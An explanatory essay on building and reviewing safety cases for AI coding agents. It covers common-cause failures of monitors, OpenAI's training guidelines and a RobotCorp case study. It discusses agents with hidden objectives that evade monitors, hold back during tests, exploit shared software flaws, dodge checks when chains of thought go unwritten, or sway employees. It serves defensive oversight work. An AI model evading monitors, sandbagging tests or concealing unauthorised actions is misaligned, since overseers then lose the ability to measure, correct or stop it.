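| Assumption | Attempts | Stopped by safeguards | Blocked by proofs | Serious actions a year |
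|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless, unrelated failures | 1 in 10,000 tasks | 99% | 90% | 0.1 |
| Deliberate attempts that often evade the safeguards | 1 in 10,000 tasks | 50% | 90% | 5 |
| As above, and the agent uses only open routes | 1 in 10,000 tasks | 50% | None | 50 |
| As above, and the agent held back during the tests | 1 in 1,000 tasks | 50% | None | 500 |

The figure of 1 in 1,000 in the last row is invented. All four rows are compatible with the same test results, 300 attacks and valid proofs.

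### Common causes

A *common cause* is a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once. In this example, the hidden objective is a common cause because it makes the test record uninformative, helps attempts get past the monitor and directs them towards the open routes.

Safety engineers met a similar problem in software that had no aims, when Knight and Leveson's separately written programs tended to fail on the same inputs. Even if two safeguards share only a small fraction of their failures, the second can lose most of its benefit. Suppose two monitors each miss 1 attempt in 100. If their failures are independent, both miss 1 attempt in 10,000. If a tenth of each monitor's misses come from a shared fault, both miss about 1 in 900. A third monitor with the same fault would barely help, since all three would still miss about 1 in 1,000.

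Deliberate harm is harder to account for. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, writes that safety assurance usually focuses on harm from a system's intended use rather than from adversarial use. A misaligned agent is an adversary inside the system. Long argues that it isn't clear how to apply safety engineering to advanced AI, or whether it works there, because attempts immediately run into unsolved scientific problems. A reviewer can accept that and still look for common causes of failure that people already understand.

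Safeguards that share software can fail together. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI, while testing its defences, found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that several popular web programs use. The flaw could let attackers run their own code on an affected system by sending it malicious data. Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, before anyone knew that the problem affected security, but no new version had come out. If the coding company's gateway and monitor both used the old version, one malicious file might defeat both. A proof about the gateway wouldn't prevent this if it assumed that Brotli worked correctly.

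A mistaken belief can also cause a model and its monitors to fail together. In Anthropic's misconfigured tests, Claude Mythos 5 explained away evidence that its target was real, and the monitors that read its reasoning made the same mistake.

The coding company can list what its safeguards share, such as software libraries, administrator accounts, sources of information and the people who respond to alerts. It can then disable or corrupt each shared item in an isolated copy of the system and see which safeguards still work. This won't reveal a hidden objective, but it may uncover the faults that an agent with one would exploit.

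### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In September 2026, OpenAI published early guidelines for a combined argument in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines cover three layers of protection: alignment training, containment and monitoring.

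For alignment training, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to clean up training data so that models aren't rewarded for exploiting loopholes. OpenAI also wants them to track how often models recognise tests, set thresholds for blocking a run, and keep models' chains of thought hidden from automated graders.

To test containment, OpenAI proposes attacking the sandbox with saved versions of the models in training. The attacks should also cover every service a model could reach, such as a stored copy of the internet. Developers should keep tamper-proof records of the agents' actions.

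Monitoring should catch known kinds of misaligned behaviour. According to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. Another member of the team must also write a dissent, looking for gaps in the safety case and assessing the risk separately. The training team must respond to it. The senior reviewers include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run.

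The dissent and the vetoes help check a team's enthusiasm for its own model. But a dissenter inside the company may share the team's assumptions, and everyone involved works for a company that wants the model finished. Outside reviewers don't share that interest, though they usually have less access.

Two of the three layers, alignment and monitoring, also share a weakness. In November OpenAI wrote that monitoring is easier when a model states an intention to cheat in its chain of thought. Developers also use the chain of thought to judge whether a model recognises tests. If models stopped writing such thoughts down, both alignment measurement and monitoring would get worse. OpenAI says it relies more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training because alignment is less certain then. Of those two, sandboxing protects better against this weakness, because a sandbox with no internet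 connection would still block an agent, provided the agent couldn't break out.

The guidelines describe what a safety case should contain, but they aren't a completed case for any model. The Indian Express notes that they cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model by staff or customers. The coding company therefore can't cite them to support its own claim. A developer that adopted all three layers would still have to estimate how often they would fail together.

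thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but doesn't think that following them all would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He particularly wants OpenAI to treat an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. That would improve the arithmetic too, because blocked attempts are the best evidence from real use of how often an agent tries.

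### RobotCorp

In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues went further in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* and worked through a decision for an invented company, RobotCorp. RobotCorp makes robots that work beside people in places such as car factories. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to help write the robots' software. The company requires a very low risk of injury, and losses below $10 million from failures in code the agent helped write.

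Over 12 weeks, a team of four played the safety experts and the decision-maker. They began with a plan to use Gemini throughout the company and hoped to build on DeepMind's argument that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming. But that argument relied on Google's own oversight, and the argument's outside reviewers took severe harm to mean losses above $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit.

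The team narrowed the plan to a coding agent for product developers. They also expanded the system in their safety case to include how RobotCorp develops software, how it learns from mistakes and the surroundings its robots work in. This gave them more places to add safeguards. They still couldn't justify deployment, so they changed the decision to whether RobotCorp should pay for more safeguards and evidence.

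They also compared their case with a report by Britain's National Protective Security Authority on insider threats. They found they hadn't considered whether the AI might influence employees to do harm, or help a malicious person get access to systems and data. Either could defeat a safeguard that depends on an employee's approval.

RobotCorp's case included little evidence that the new safeguards would work, and no analysis of the remaining risk or of how confident anyone should be in the conclusion. The example therefore gives no failure rate to compare with the coding company's, but it shows that a reviewer can reach a useful decision other than yes or no.

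Barrett and colleagues also want decision-makers to record what they don't understand, and whether the decision depends on it. The coding company's reviewer doesn't need to follow the proof about the gateway if an independent checker has accepted it. Not knowing who can add a server to the approved list is more serious, because one wrong entry could let customer records out. When the RobotCorp team did this, they had to admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had helped to build. They devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but haven't yet tried them.

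### The reviewer's decision

The reviewer can take the combined case in five steps:

1. Check that all the figures describe the same version of the agent, with the same tools and permissions.
2. Ask how each figure would change if the agent were trying to cause harm.
3. Look for faults that would change several figures at once, and estimate how likely they are.
4. Work out the expected number of serious actions, allowing for these possibilities, and compare it with the limit.
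5. Find out who can stop the agent, and whether they can do it before the next attempt.

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| The expected number is within the limit even after allowing for deliberate harm and common causes, and someone can stop the agent in time | Approve until the claim expires |
| The number is too high because of particular tasks or permissions that the company can remove | Approve a narrower use |
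| The decision depends on a figure that nobody has measured but someone could | Ask for more evidence, and agree beforehand what result would be good enough |
| A plausible fault would break the limit, and no available evidence or restriction would change that | Refuse |
| Testers find that the agent deliberately concealed a serious unauthorised action | Refuse this version |

Narrowing an agent's use makes it safer only if it changes what the agent can do. Barrett and colleagues suggest asking whether a safety case is coherent only because someone has narrowed the system boundary. If the coding company removes its agent's access to customer records, the risk of a leak falls. But the employee who approves code changes can still make the same mistakes if the company leaves them out of the safety case.

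The company's six-month claim allows an expected 0.05 serious actions. On the best assumptions, careless failures alone could account for all 0.05, leaving no allowance for deliberate harm. The reviewer should therefore reject the original plan and consider a narrower one. Suppose the company replaces enough real customer records with invented ones to halve the risk from careless failures, to 0.025.

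The company can also limit deliberate harm by withdrawing the agent after the first caught attempt. If the safeguards catch half of all attempts, the company should expect at most one serious action before the withdrawal, under the same assumptions as in the control example. This figure doesn't depend on the 30,000 tests, so it holds even if the agent recognised every test as a test.

The decision now depends on how likely a hidden objective is. If the tests and the internal audit miss different objectives, the chance is 0.9 per cent and the total is about 0.034 serious actions. That is within the limit, so the reviewer can approve the narrower plan. If they tend to miss the same objectives, the chance is 3.1 per cent and the total is about 0.055, slightly over the limit.

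The reviewer should therefore ask the developer what share of implanted objectives its auditors find in models that have already passed the behavioural tests. To bring the total within the limit, the auditors would have to find at least 42 per cent of these objectives while still raising false alarms on no more than 10 per cent of models that have none. Until the developer can show this, the company could give the agent no access to customer records. If that made half of the missed attempts harmless, the total would fall to about 0.04, and the agent could start on the remaining tasks in January.
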